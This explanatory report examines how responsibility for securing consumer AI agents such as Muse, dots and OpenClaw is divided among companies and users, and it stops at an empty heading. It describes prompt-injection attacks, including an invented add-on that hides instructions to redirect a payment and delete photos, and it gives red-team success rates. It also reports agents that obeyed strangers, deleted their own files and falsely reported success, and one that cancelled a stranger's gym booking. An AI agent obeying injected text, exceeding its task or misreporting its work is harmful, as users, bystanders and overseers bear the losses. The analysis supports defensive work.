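# How responsibility for securing consumer AI agents is shared among platforms, app makers, add-on authors and users

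## What is a consumer AI agent, and who has a hand in it?

A consumer AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a private person on their device or accounts, such as sending an email, booking a hotel or paying a bill. A chatbot only returns text, and the reader decides what to do with it. Agents became a mass consumer product in September 2026, when Meta and OpenAI launched rival agents three weeks apart.

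When software acts for a user instead of only answering questions, different people can be at fault. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that when software only analyses and presents information, a human still makes the final decision, at least in theory. With an agent, the user sets the goal and the software works out the means, so it may do things the user neither wanted nor expected. Several companies, and often a few people the user doesn't know, contribute to what the agent does.

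### One task, step by step

Suppose someone types "pay the plumber's invoice" into an agent that can reach their email and their bank account. Two pieces of software handle the request. The AI model takes in text and returns text, and the program around it holds the connections to the mailbox, the files and the bank. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes what passes between the two, in roughly the following order.

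1. **The request.** The program sends the model the user's words, a description of the situation and a list of tools. A tool is any function that the program can run, such as searching the mailbox or opening a web page.
2. **The plan.** The model returns text: find the invoice, read the amount and the account number, open the bank's website, enter the payment. The model keeps no memory of earlier exchanges, so the program has to send the story so far each time.
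3. **The tool call.** The reply also names a tool and the inputs for it, for example a mailbox search for "plumber invoice". So far nothing has happened outside the model.
4. **The permission check.** The program compares the tool call with what the user has allowed. The operating system or the email service may run a check of its own and refuse. Before a sensitive step the program may show a confirmation prompt, a request that the user approve the action first.
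5. **The action.** The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the loop starts again.
6. **The record.** The program writes each step to a log.

OpenAI's *Computer using agent* described the same loop in 2025 for a model that works through an ordinary screen. The model receives a screenshot, clicks or types, and receives another screenshot, repeating this until the task is done or it needs the user. Newer products add a separate check at the fourth step. Meta (2026) runs a separate agent, Sentinel, beside its Muse agent, and Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before its agents act.

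Burgess puts most weight on the gap between the third step and the fifth. However bad the model's suggestion, the surrounding program determines whether and how to carry it out. That is correct as engineering, and it gives whoever writes the program considerable power over the outcome. But a program can block only what it has some means of detecting as wrong, and the fifth step makes this hard because the user's request, the plumber's email and the bank's web page all reach the model as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in a web page, message or file that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes help pages in which OpenAI says its defences reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

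A permission, granted by the user or the operating system, lets software reach particular data or functions. Unlike a confirmation prompt, it covers a whole class of actions ahead of time. Permissions can be fine-grained. Muse's users, for instance, choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it. Permissions can also outlast the task that prompted them. Xcelcor notes that once a user approves a login for one of OpenAI's agents, the agent stays signed in to that website until the session expires. Many older services offer only full access or none. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, ran into this problem when she looked into hiring a human assistant. *GPT agent is standing by* quotes her as saying that either the person acts fully on your behalf, and could defraud you, or they can't do anything useful.

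An add-on is a skill, plug-in or tool connection that extends what an agent can do. Some are official links to a large company's service, but many are open-source files by someone the user has never heard of. An add-on may bring new functions, new text for the model to read, or both. The text can steer an agent that already has the necessary permissions, but it is easy to overlook because a file of plain-English directions does not look like software.

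### The agents people use in late 2026

Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the United States, runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. People talk to it in an app or through WhatsApp. According to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, it can connect to the email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps the user chooses. Social Media Today reported that it also draws on the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles, and SiliconANGLE observed that it needs far more personal information than either of those apps can access. It pays with a one-time card number from Link, a wallet made by the payments company Stripe, so the real card details stay hidden from it. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or completes a purchase, though according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can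 shop, send emails*, it does "low-risk" tasks without approval.

OpenAI's agents, called dots, work inside ChatGPT. They run on the GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own cloud computer, as TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported at the launch. Plug-ins can link a dot to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page. At first a dot can reach nothing beyond its own machine. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that it asked for further permissions as tasks required them, and that he could let it use the files and apps on his Mac, but only on one Mac at a time. On December 2 OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, as its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced, so European and British law now applies to dots.

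OpenClaw is the open-source agent on which Meta modelled Muse. It runs on the user's own computer rather than in a company's cloud, uses a model that the user picks, and can reach whatever files, programs and accounts the user opens to it. Its add-ons come largely from a public catalogue, ClawHub. By contrast, the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini, reach other apps mainly through functions that those apps' makers have opened to them (Apple calls its version App Intents), and the operating system enforces permissions on that access.

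The cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) that he would not give Muse or dots his email, banking details or health records, because an attacker could exploit the agents or they could go beyond his instructions. An agent can go beyond its instructions without an attacker's involvement. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent deleted data belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she gave it access to her email.

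### The parties behind an action

The *model provider* trains and supplies the underlying AI model. The *agent maker*, a company or an open-source project, turns the model into an agent by creating the surrounding program, the confirmation prompts and the log. The *platform vendor* controls the operating system on which the agent runs or the app store through which it reaches users. An *add-on author* writes an extension, which users install from a public catalogue called a *registry*. The *host service* is the bank, shop, website or app on which the agent acts. It may object to agents; Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use them. The *user* sets the goal and grants permissions. A *bystander* is someone who never agreed to the agent's use but may be harmed by it, such as a person who receives an email that the agent should not have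 sent.

Reed and colleagues use a shorter chain of developer, deployer, user and recipient, in which the deployer is the business that adapts a model for a particular use and the recipient is the bystander. The EU's AI Act causes confusion by using "deployer" for the party they call the user. They point out that knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Developers know their models' limitations but not what people will use them for, while users know what they want done but may not know about failures a developer has already seen. Some risks don't belong to any one party because they arise only when separately made parts are combined.

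One company can fill several of these roles. Meta trains the Muse Spark model, builds the agent, runs the computer that the agent works on and owns some of the apps it draws on. On a phone, it still depends on Apple or Google as platform vendor. Google has a model, an assistant, an operating system, an app store and an email service. With OpenClaw, the roles are spread among different parties, and the user does some of the agent maker's work by installing the program, picking the model and setting the limits. A company that holds several roles can see more of the system and has fewer others to blame. A hobbyist running OpenClaw may be the only person who knows how the parts fit together, and may have only a limited understanding of them.

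### An invented case: the plumber's invoice

Ruth has an AI agent on her laptop. She has given it standing permission to read her mail, manage her files and use her bank account. She installs a free add-on from a registry to help it with bills. The add-on's text contains a hidden instruction to replace the account number on the next invoice and then delete the user's pictures.

Ruth asks the agent to pay her plumber's invoice for $1,800. It finds the right email and loads the add-on, and the model treats the hidden text as part of its instructions. A confirmation prompt shows the plumber's name and the amount but no account number, and Ruth approves it. The money goes by bank transfer to a thief, who empties the receiving account the same day. The agent then deletes a folder of family photographs that she has not backed up. It doesn't prompt her first because she had already let it manage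 her files. The plumber, a bystander, has still not been paid.

| Label | Role | Part in the case |
|---|---|---|
| ModelCo | Model provider | Supplies the model that treated the hidden text as an instruction |
| AgentCo | Agent maker | Wrote the program, the confirmation prompt and the file permission |
| PlatformCo | Platform vendor | Makes the laptop's operating system and the app store that carried the agent |
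| RegistryCo | Registry | Listed the add-on, free of charge |
| AddOnDev | Add-on author | Published the add-on under a username |
| BankCo | Bank, as host service | Holds Ruth's account and sent the transfer |

Nobody can trace the thief. AddOnDev may be the thief or a hobbyist whose account the thief took over. The case leaves this open because some rules depend on which is true.

AgentCo's product is less strict than some real ones. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI requires users to take over and make money transfers themselves. That rule would have helped Ruth only if she had checked the account number against the plumber's own email. If she had copied it from the agent's summary, she would still have paid the thief.

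### Three meanings of "responsible"

People can take the question of who is responsible for Ruth's losses in three ways. The first is about *control*, or who could have prevented the harm. RegistryCo could have scanned the add-on before listing it, and AgentCo could have put the account number in the prompt. The second is about *duty*, or whether a law, a contract or an accepted standard required them to do so. The third is about *liability*, or who has to pay. The answers can differ. An insurer pays for a fire it could not have prevented. Ruth could have opened the add-on's file and read it, but that doesn't mean she had to. If AddOnDev is the thief, AddOnDev owes Ruth everything she lost, but she can't collect it because nobody can find AddOnDev.

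Arguments about agents often slide from one meaning of responsibility to another. Burgess holds that whoever receives an output and is free to refuse it is responsible for accepting it, which he calls the Downstream Principle. On that view, ModelCo's bad suggestion matters less than AgentCo's decision to build a program that carried it out, and the user bears final responsibility for using the whole chain. This is useful as an account of control because it directs attention to the points where someone could have said no, but it is much weaker as an account of duty. Ruth was free to refuse the payment, but the prompt did not show her the one fact that would have given her a reason to. Burgess also lets terms and conditions shift responsibility for safe use to the user, though he grants that people often agree to them "with only half a thought".

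Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but would still hold the AI's user primarily responsible. The users they have in mind, though, are regulated businesses such as banks, which have compliance duties and staff to meet them. Ruth is a consumer with neither, so holding her primarily responsible would need a different justification.

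## How do personal agents fail, and who could stop each failure?

Ruth suffered losses in the case of the plumber's invoice because hidden text steered her agent and the agent had enough access to send money and delete photographs. Personal agents also fail without an attacker, when they go beyond their instructions to reach a goal or when the user sets them up carelessly. These four failures often occur together, but different parties can prevent each one. Some parties can only reduce the damage or see it happening.

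### Prompt injection from what the agent reads

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives an example of prompt injection in its guide *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. An email contains hidden instructions for the agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. If the agent saves these instructions to its memory, it may keep following them in later tasks.

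Model providers can train a model to rank its user's instructions above text from third parties, which makes successful attacks rarer. The agent maker can add classifiers, programs trained to recognise attacks, but these also miss some attacks. It can also set limits outside the model, where text the model reads can't change them. The Forum describes one such design, called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a short computer program. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any use that breaks a fixed policy. On Ruth's laptop, the interpreter could refuse to pay an account whose number didn't come from the plumber's invoice. This would work only if the policy treated the add-on as untrusted, but people install add-ons because they want the agent to follow them.

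The other parties can do less. A mail service or website can remove hostile text it recognises, and a registry can do the same for add-ons. The user usually can't see the text and can only restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

What each company can see depends on where the software runs. A model provider can inspect the text its model processes on its own servers. Meta and OpenAI can in principle also see what an agent does on a cloud computer they run. The OpenClaw project sees none of this, because its program runs on the user's machine.

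### How often the attacks succeed

Model providers test their models against prompt injection and publish the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a July report on its Claude Opus 5 model, reports some of the lowest attack success rates. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, so someone who runs Opus 5 inside OpenClaw can't rely on it.

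An attack's success rate also depends on the attacker's skill. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. A success rate of zero against such an attacker is good evidence of protection from known techniques, but weaker evidence of protection from new ones.

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on its route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an agent that reads email. According to February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated an ordinary screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the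 time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. None of these figures describes the models behind dots and Muse.

An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can become likely to work when repeated. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula tends to overstate the danger to any one person. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts near-certain success long before the 200th attempt, yet Opus 4.6 withstood the attack in about a fifth of cases even without safeguards. Presumably some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, however often the attacker tries.

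An attacker who targets many people at once doesn't need to succeed against any particular one. Suppose 15 hostile emails reach each of 100,000 agents. If Gray Swan's 2.0% success rate held for those emails, about 2,000 agents would follow the instructions. If each victim lost $1,800, as Ruth did, the thief would collect $3.6 million.

### Agents that take orders from strangers

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to hide anything. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions. Each had an owner who had set it up and controlled it, but most of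 the attacks came from people with no authority over the agent.

The paper describes 11 cases in which agents failed and five in which they resisted. Outsiders obtained private information just by asking. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a non-owner who claimed to be short of time, then gave him the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to give out a Social Security number but handed over the whole email that contained it. One researcher changed their display name to the owner's. In the original channel, the agent noticed that the account's ID number didn't match and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request.

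The agents did better against attacks that were easy to recognize. One agent refused to follow instructions hidden in an image or in encoded text, and rejected more than 14 variations on a fake administrator's command.

Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves and whom its actions affect. The agents did not reliably answer to their owners, even though people tend to hold owners responsible. By default they satisfied "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". Owners also could not rely on the agents' reports. One agent agreed to delete an outsider's secret email, wiped its owner's local email set-up in the attempt and reported success, although the email was still in the mailbox on the mail company's website. It is hard to hold owners responsible for supervising an agent that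 follows other people's orders and then misreports what it did.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses in an early system with very few restrictions, and a commercial agent with a separate checker might have blocked some of the actions. Some of the failures also have a simple fix. The agent maker or an OpenClaw user could write the owner's permanent ID number into the agent's instructions, so that someone on Discord could no longer pass as the owner by copying their name. This is much harder across services that don't share such an ID.

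Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a structural feature of these systems, because a model can't reliably check who wrote an instruction. This is a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but a weaker objection to designs such as CaMeL, whose guarantees come from the interpreter.

### Access broader than the task needs

An agent that follows the wrong instructions can do only what its access allows. Security practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quotes an assessment that OpenClaw has all three.

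One proposed rule would forbid any agent to combine them. But an ordinary email assistant reads messages from strangers, searches a private inbox and sends replies, so the rule would prohibit one of the most obvious uses of an agent. Narrower limits would block fewer uses. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting an agent read mail only from trusted senders, or send it only to approved recipients. If Ruth's agent could have paid only accounts she had approved beforehand, the thief would have received nothing, though she would have had to enter a new plumber's details herself.

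Ruth's agent needed one email and one payment, but it had standing permission to use her mail, files and bank account. AgentCo could have asked for access when the task required it and given it up afterwards, which the Forum calls adaptive least privilege. This works well for a single invoice but is a nuisance for a recurring job, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, because the user must keep granting the same access.

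The user can refuse a broad permission, but only if the agent maker and the host service offer something narrower. BankCo could, for example, let agents prepare payments without sending them. PlatformCo can restrict which files and apps the agent reaches on the laptop, but not what it does inside an online bank account. ModelCo cannot control what Ruth and AgentCo connect to its model. Unlike a hidden instruction, excess access is visible in advance to anyone who reads the list of permissions. AgentCo wrote that list and was better placed than Ruth to know what the permissions would let the agent do.

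### Going beyond instructions to reach a goal

An agent looks for steps that lead to its goal, but a user's request seldom lists the steps that are off limits. The agent may therefore find a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, calls this "specification gaming" (ASD, 2026).

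The agency was responding to an ABC News report of August 10, 2026, by Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells the story in detail. Andrew, an Australian running OpenClaw on Anthropic's Claude, asked his agent to book a popular gym class. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place as a test, which had moved Andrew up to third.

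Andrew told the agent to undo this, and it answered that it couldn't. According to its messages, the booking software checked whether a user was entitled to make a reservation or join a waitlist, but ran no such check on cancellations. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the waitlist but not restore their place, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the end.

According to these later accounts, the ABC's evidence consists of Andrew's story and the agent's WhatsApp messages. None of these accounts cites the booking system's records. The booking-software company told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. ASD's notice repeats the ABC's report without confirming it, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the agent "allegedly" hacked the system. The messages show what the agent reported, but they don't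 prove that a stranger lost a place. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents sometimes incorrectly reported success.

The order of events is also unclear. The Next Web, citing the ABC, reports that the first cancellation came before Andrew asked to move up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that his request came first. The order affects how much blame he deserves. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something that no legitimate feature offered, but this argument is much weaker if the agent had already acted. The agent's message that it had "tested" the flaw and that Andrew had "already" moved up is consistent with either order.

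If the agent's description is right, the booking-software company could have prevented the cancellation with a check it already ran on two other functions. That would have fixed one flaw in one company's software. An agent's maker can protect more broadly by requiring approval before any action that affects someone else or can't be undone. But the agent's program must first recognise such an action, and a request to cancel a stranger's reservation may look much like a request to cancel the user's own. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told PBS that a string of actions by an agent could lead to a cyberattack, so checking each step separately may miss their combined effect.

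A model provider can train its models to stay within ordinary limits, and users can state those limits in their prompts. Graham Barlow of TechRadar now ends his prompts by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This is sensible, but nothing stops a model that ignores the instruction. ASD's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review what they do is more dependable, though less convenient. The person on the waitlist had no way to protect themselves, and apparently nobody told them what had happened.

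### Careless set-up by the user

Shapira and colleagues point out that a user who installs OpenClaw on a personal computer gives it, by default, access to all the files, stored passwords and services on that machine. They ran their agents on separate virtual machines for this reason. A user can also leave an agent's controls open to the internet. Krebs on Security (2026) reported hundreds of such servers and quoted a warning that an intruder could filter the agent's messages and alter its replies before the owner saw them. The intruder could presumably also change the payee's name in a confirmation prompt, so the prompt would no longer protect the user.

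The user is in the best position to prevent these mistakes but may not know how. Even AI researchers had trouble. *Agents of Chaos* calls configuration "a messy, failure-prone process" and reports that the agents often got stuck until a person stepped in. Agent makers can help by choosing safe defaults, such as starting with no access to the user's accounts and refusing connections from outside. With Muse and dots, Meta and OpenAI run the machines, so users avoid most of the technical work. An open-source project can choose the same defaults but can't stop users from changing them. Outsiders who scan the internet may notice an exposed server before its owner does.

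Users can also be careless after set-up. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through confirmation prompts without reading them, which creates only an illusion of oversight. More prompts can make this worse, so an agent maker can't fix every dangerous permission by adding another prompt.

### Who can prevent what

The agent maker has the widest reach because its program stands between the model and every action. It still depends on the other parties, because it can't make a bank offer narrower access, doesn't know every website's rules, and can't recognise every hostile instruction. In the table, "limits" means a party can reduce the damage but not prevent the failure.

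| Party | Prompt injection | Access too broad | Going beyond instructions | Careless set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prevents some attacks through training; can see text on its own servers | No control | Prevents some cases through training | No control |
| Agent maker | Prevents some attacks by design; can see actions in its own cloud | Prevents it where the host service offers narrower access | Prevents some cases by requiring approval | Prevents some mistakes through safe defaults |
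| Platform vendor | Limits damage on the device | Limits what the agent reaches on the device | Limits damage on the device | Limits damage on the device |
| Add-on author or registry | Prevents some attacks that arrive in add-ons | Limits it by asking for less access | No control | No control |
| Host service | Prevents some attacks by removing hostile text | Prevents some of it by offering only narrow access | Prevents actions that its own checks refuse; can see them in its records | Limits damage by refusing suspicious actions |
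| User | Limits damage through permissions; rarely sees the attack | Prevents it where a narrower choice exists | Limits damage by reviewing actions; may see it too late | Prevents it, given enough knowledge |

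## What do agent makers take on, and what is left to users?

Agent makers can prevent more of these failures than anyone else, and in 2026 they published accounts of how they try to. Their contracts with users deal with the failures that still happen. OpenAI's terms put most of the consequences on the user, who chooses what the agent may do and is supposed to watch it. This makes sense only if people can watch an agent well enough to catch its mistakes, and most of the evidence suggests they can't.

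### The safeguards that companies describe

Defences start with the model's training. OpenAI uses language models to attack its agent automatically and find prompt injections that unfold over many steps. When a new kind of attack works, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and uses the record of the attack to improve its monitoring, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. Someone outside the company may still find an attack first.

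Filters catch some of what training misses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when Claude fetches a web page or a file, a separate program checks the text for attempts to hijack the model and adds a warning if it finds one. Other filters check what leaves the agent. An agent can give away private data by loading a web address that contains it, for example to display an image, and OpenAI warns that the user may never notice. A list of trusted websites doesn't solve this, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers therefore stop their agents from automatically loading any address that isn't already in a public index. An address made up to carry Ruth's bank details wouldn't be in the index, so the agent wouldn't load it automatically.

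Isolation limits the damage when hostile text gets past the filters. Meta stores passwords where Muse can use them but not see them, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal them, though it could still make Muse misuse an account already signed in. Meta also plans a version that encrypts everything on the agent's machine with a key only the user holds, so even Meta couldn't read it. That would improve privacy but presumably make it harder for Meta to work out why an agent had misbehaved.

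Some safeguards depend on the user. OpenAI lets people write Custom Rules for their dots. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI also added a Lockdown Mode that restricts what ChatGPT can do, and "Elevated Risk" labels that warn users before they take a step such as opening an external link. Muse keeps an audit trail of what it has done and what it plans to do. The plans are more useful for preventing harm, if the user reads them in time.

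Meta's announcement doesn't mention a cap on Muse's total spending. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulates attacks on agents, illustrates why a cap matters. When the rules let small payments through without approval, an attacker who split a large payment into small ones succeeded every time. Adding a limit on the total blocked every such attack.

Anthropic now replaces most approvals with an automated check called auto mode. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a classifier reviews each proposed action, allows safe ones and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual Claude Code subscribers in August 2026,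 and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

### What the terms leave to users

The section on dots in OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated November 13, 2026) makes users responsible for the actions these agents take, the content they share and the transactions they make. Users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, and review the agent's actions and communications. They must also monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider, whose own rules affect whether users get their money back. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to September 30, the day after dots launched. A broader clause in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* makes users responsible for all activity under their accounts.

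The service terms are just as firm about third-party apps, which people use at their own risk. OpenAI may review or remove an app but has no obligation to do so. The company tells users, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy, which means reading two documents for each app.

For any feature it offers as a beta, OpenAI disclaims all warranties (promises about a product's quality) as far as the law allows, including any promise that the user's content will be secure or "not lost or damaged". OpenAI gives its business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses or legal costs, mainly against claims that ChatGPT's output infringes intellectual property. The service terms offer consumers no indemnity for what a dot does.

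Software companies also commonly cap the damages they will pay. OpenAI's general US terms of December 2024 limited its total liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. If AgentCo used that formula and Ruth paid $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 of her $1,800, and only after showing that AgentCo was liable. Courts might not enforce every such clause.

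Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, introduced similar terms days after Meta bought it. They made users solely responsible for anything their agents did or failed to do, AiNews reported in March 2026. OpenClaw users can't expect more protection, since open-source licences typically exclude warranties and liability. Muse does come with one financial protection. When it pays through Stripe's Link, eligible purchases carry free cover for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns. This cover wouldn't help someone whose agent had sent a bank transfer to a thief.

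These terms don't strictly contradict the safety documents, because a company can truthfully say that it reduces a risk and still refuse to pay for the losses that occur anyway. It is also reasonable to argue that users should bear part of the burden, since they decide whether an agent can reach a bank account or only a calendar. If the agent maker paid for every loss, some users would grant access more freely.

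OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes "always-on agents built to handle everything", and Meta advertises that Muse keeps working after people close the app. People pay for agents like these so that they don't have to watch them, yet OpenAI's terms require users to review what the agent does. If users reviewed every action, the agent would save them little time. The terms require only oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", but a user who doesn't know how agents fail will struggle to judge what is appropriate.

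An agent maker's terms don't bind people who never accepted them, and a user can't waive those people's interests by agreeing. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when an agent reads the user's email and calendar.

### A flaw to fix or a misuse to guard against?

Vendors sometimes deny that they are responsible for fixing an attack. Over six to eight months, researchers at one security company found ways for outsiders to steal data through AI tools, exploit AI browsers and corrupt AI systems' memories. When the researchers reported these flaws, vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws were outside the scope of their security programmes, according to the company's article in Security Boulevard, *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*. The vendors accepted responsibility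 for the security of the model, but not for prompt injection or user error. The article doesn't name the vendors, and it gives only the company's account.

Other vendors have behaved less consistently. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers for reporting prompt injection attacks on their agents but kept quiet about the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. The companies treated the attacks as problems worth fixing, but their silence left users without information that might have led them to disconnect an account or install an update.

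Vendors have a serious argument that a successful prompt injection should not always count as a breach of their duty. If it did, no company could safely sell an agent that reads email. An update can usually remove an ordinary software bug, but not this weakness, which comes from how language models read text. In December 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI found it "challenging" to give firm guarantees and expected the problem to take years of work. OpenAI's security chief had already called it unsolved in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

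Users' behavior also affects the risk. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation prompts carefully, and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

Critics answer that the damage is the same whatever the cause. The Next Web notes that an attacker who uses prompt injection to steal the key to a programmer's code can do the same things with it as a conventional hacker. Others blame the design. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) said that ordinary browsers treat the web as untrusted, whereas AI browsers let a page's content shape what the software does. The security expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News that leading companies had rushed these products to market without enough security.

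OpenAI wants people to trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Willison objects to the comparison. He would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because a friend who abused that trust would face social consequences, and software faces none. If he is right, it is more important for the company behind the agent to face consequences.

The word "misuse" poorly describes most of these attacks. Some vendors class them as "social engineering", which normally means tricking a person into helping an attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker tricks the vendor's software, and the user may have done nothing unusual and seen nothing wrong.

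A test that Anthropic commissioned also shows how much depends on the vendor. The outside evaluator Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with an automated reviewer and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the results don't fairly rank the finished products. Still, every model faced the same attacks, so differences in user behaviour can't explain the results.

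Vendors can't promise that no injection will ever succeed, but they can fix the attacks they know about, warn users, and limit what a successful attack can do. Meta accepted the last of these in principle in October 2025, when it published its Agents Rule of Two, which builds on the idea of the lethal trifecta. Meta said that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of an attack. It is fair to ask less of users, who should only have to avoid giving an agent access it plainly doesn't need when the product offers a choice.

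### Do people read what they approve?

The question of what to leave to users arose with phones long before agents. In 2012, Android showed people a list of permissions before they installed an app. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. In their online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. *Are You Sure?* (2026) notes that, in research on other security warnings, people frequently disregarded notices that never changed.

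An agent can ask for more approvals in an afternoon than a phone did in a year. Most of the evidence about agents comes from programmers, who have used them longest. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% that Resilient Cyber discussed earlier in the year. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are safe to approve.

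Anthropic therefore tested this more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

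Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers were also not risking their own files and might have been more careful on their own computers. Even so, ordinary users probably would not do much better, because the testers were professionals looking at a plainly dangerous command, while a consumer may have to spot one wrong digit in an account number.

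The human reviewers added little to the classifier. They caught only six commands that it had allowed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943 of the 1,053 commands. Asking people to approve every action would therefore have increased the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

Many users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information (some reports involved both problems). One prompt showed a short, routine-looking command that ran a script, and approving it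 authorised whatever code the script contained.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 16 people who used agents. Three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, but the habit matters because a single "Always Allow" can grant access for months.

Some designers want agents to learn from a user's past decisions and stop asking about actions the user always accepts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to finish the work. An agent that learned from those approvals would mistake fatigue or pressure for consent. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required, so even carefully chosen permissions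 had not given participants the control they expected.

### Fewer prompts and better defaults

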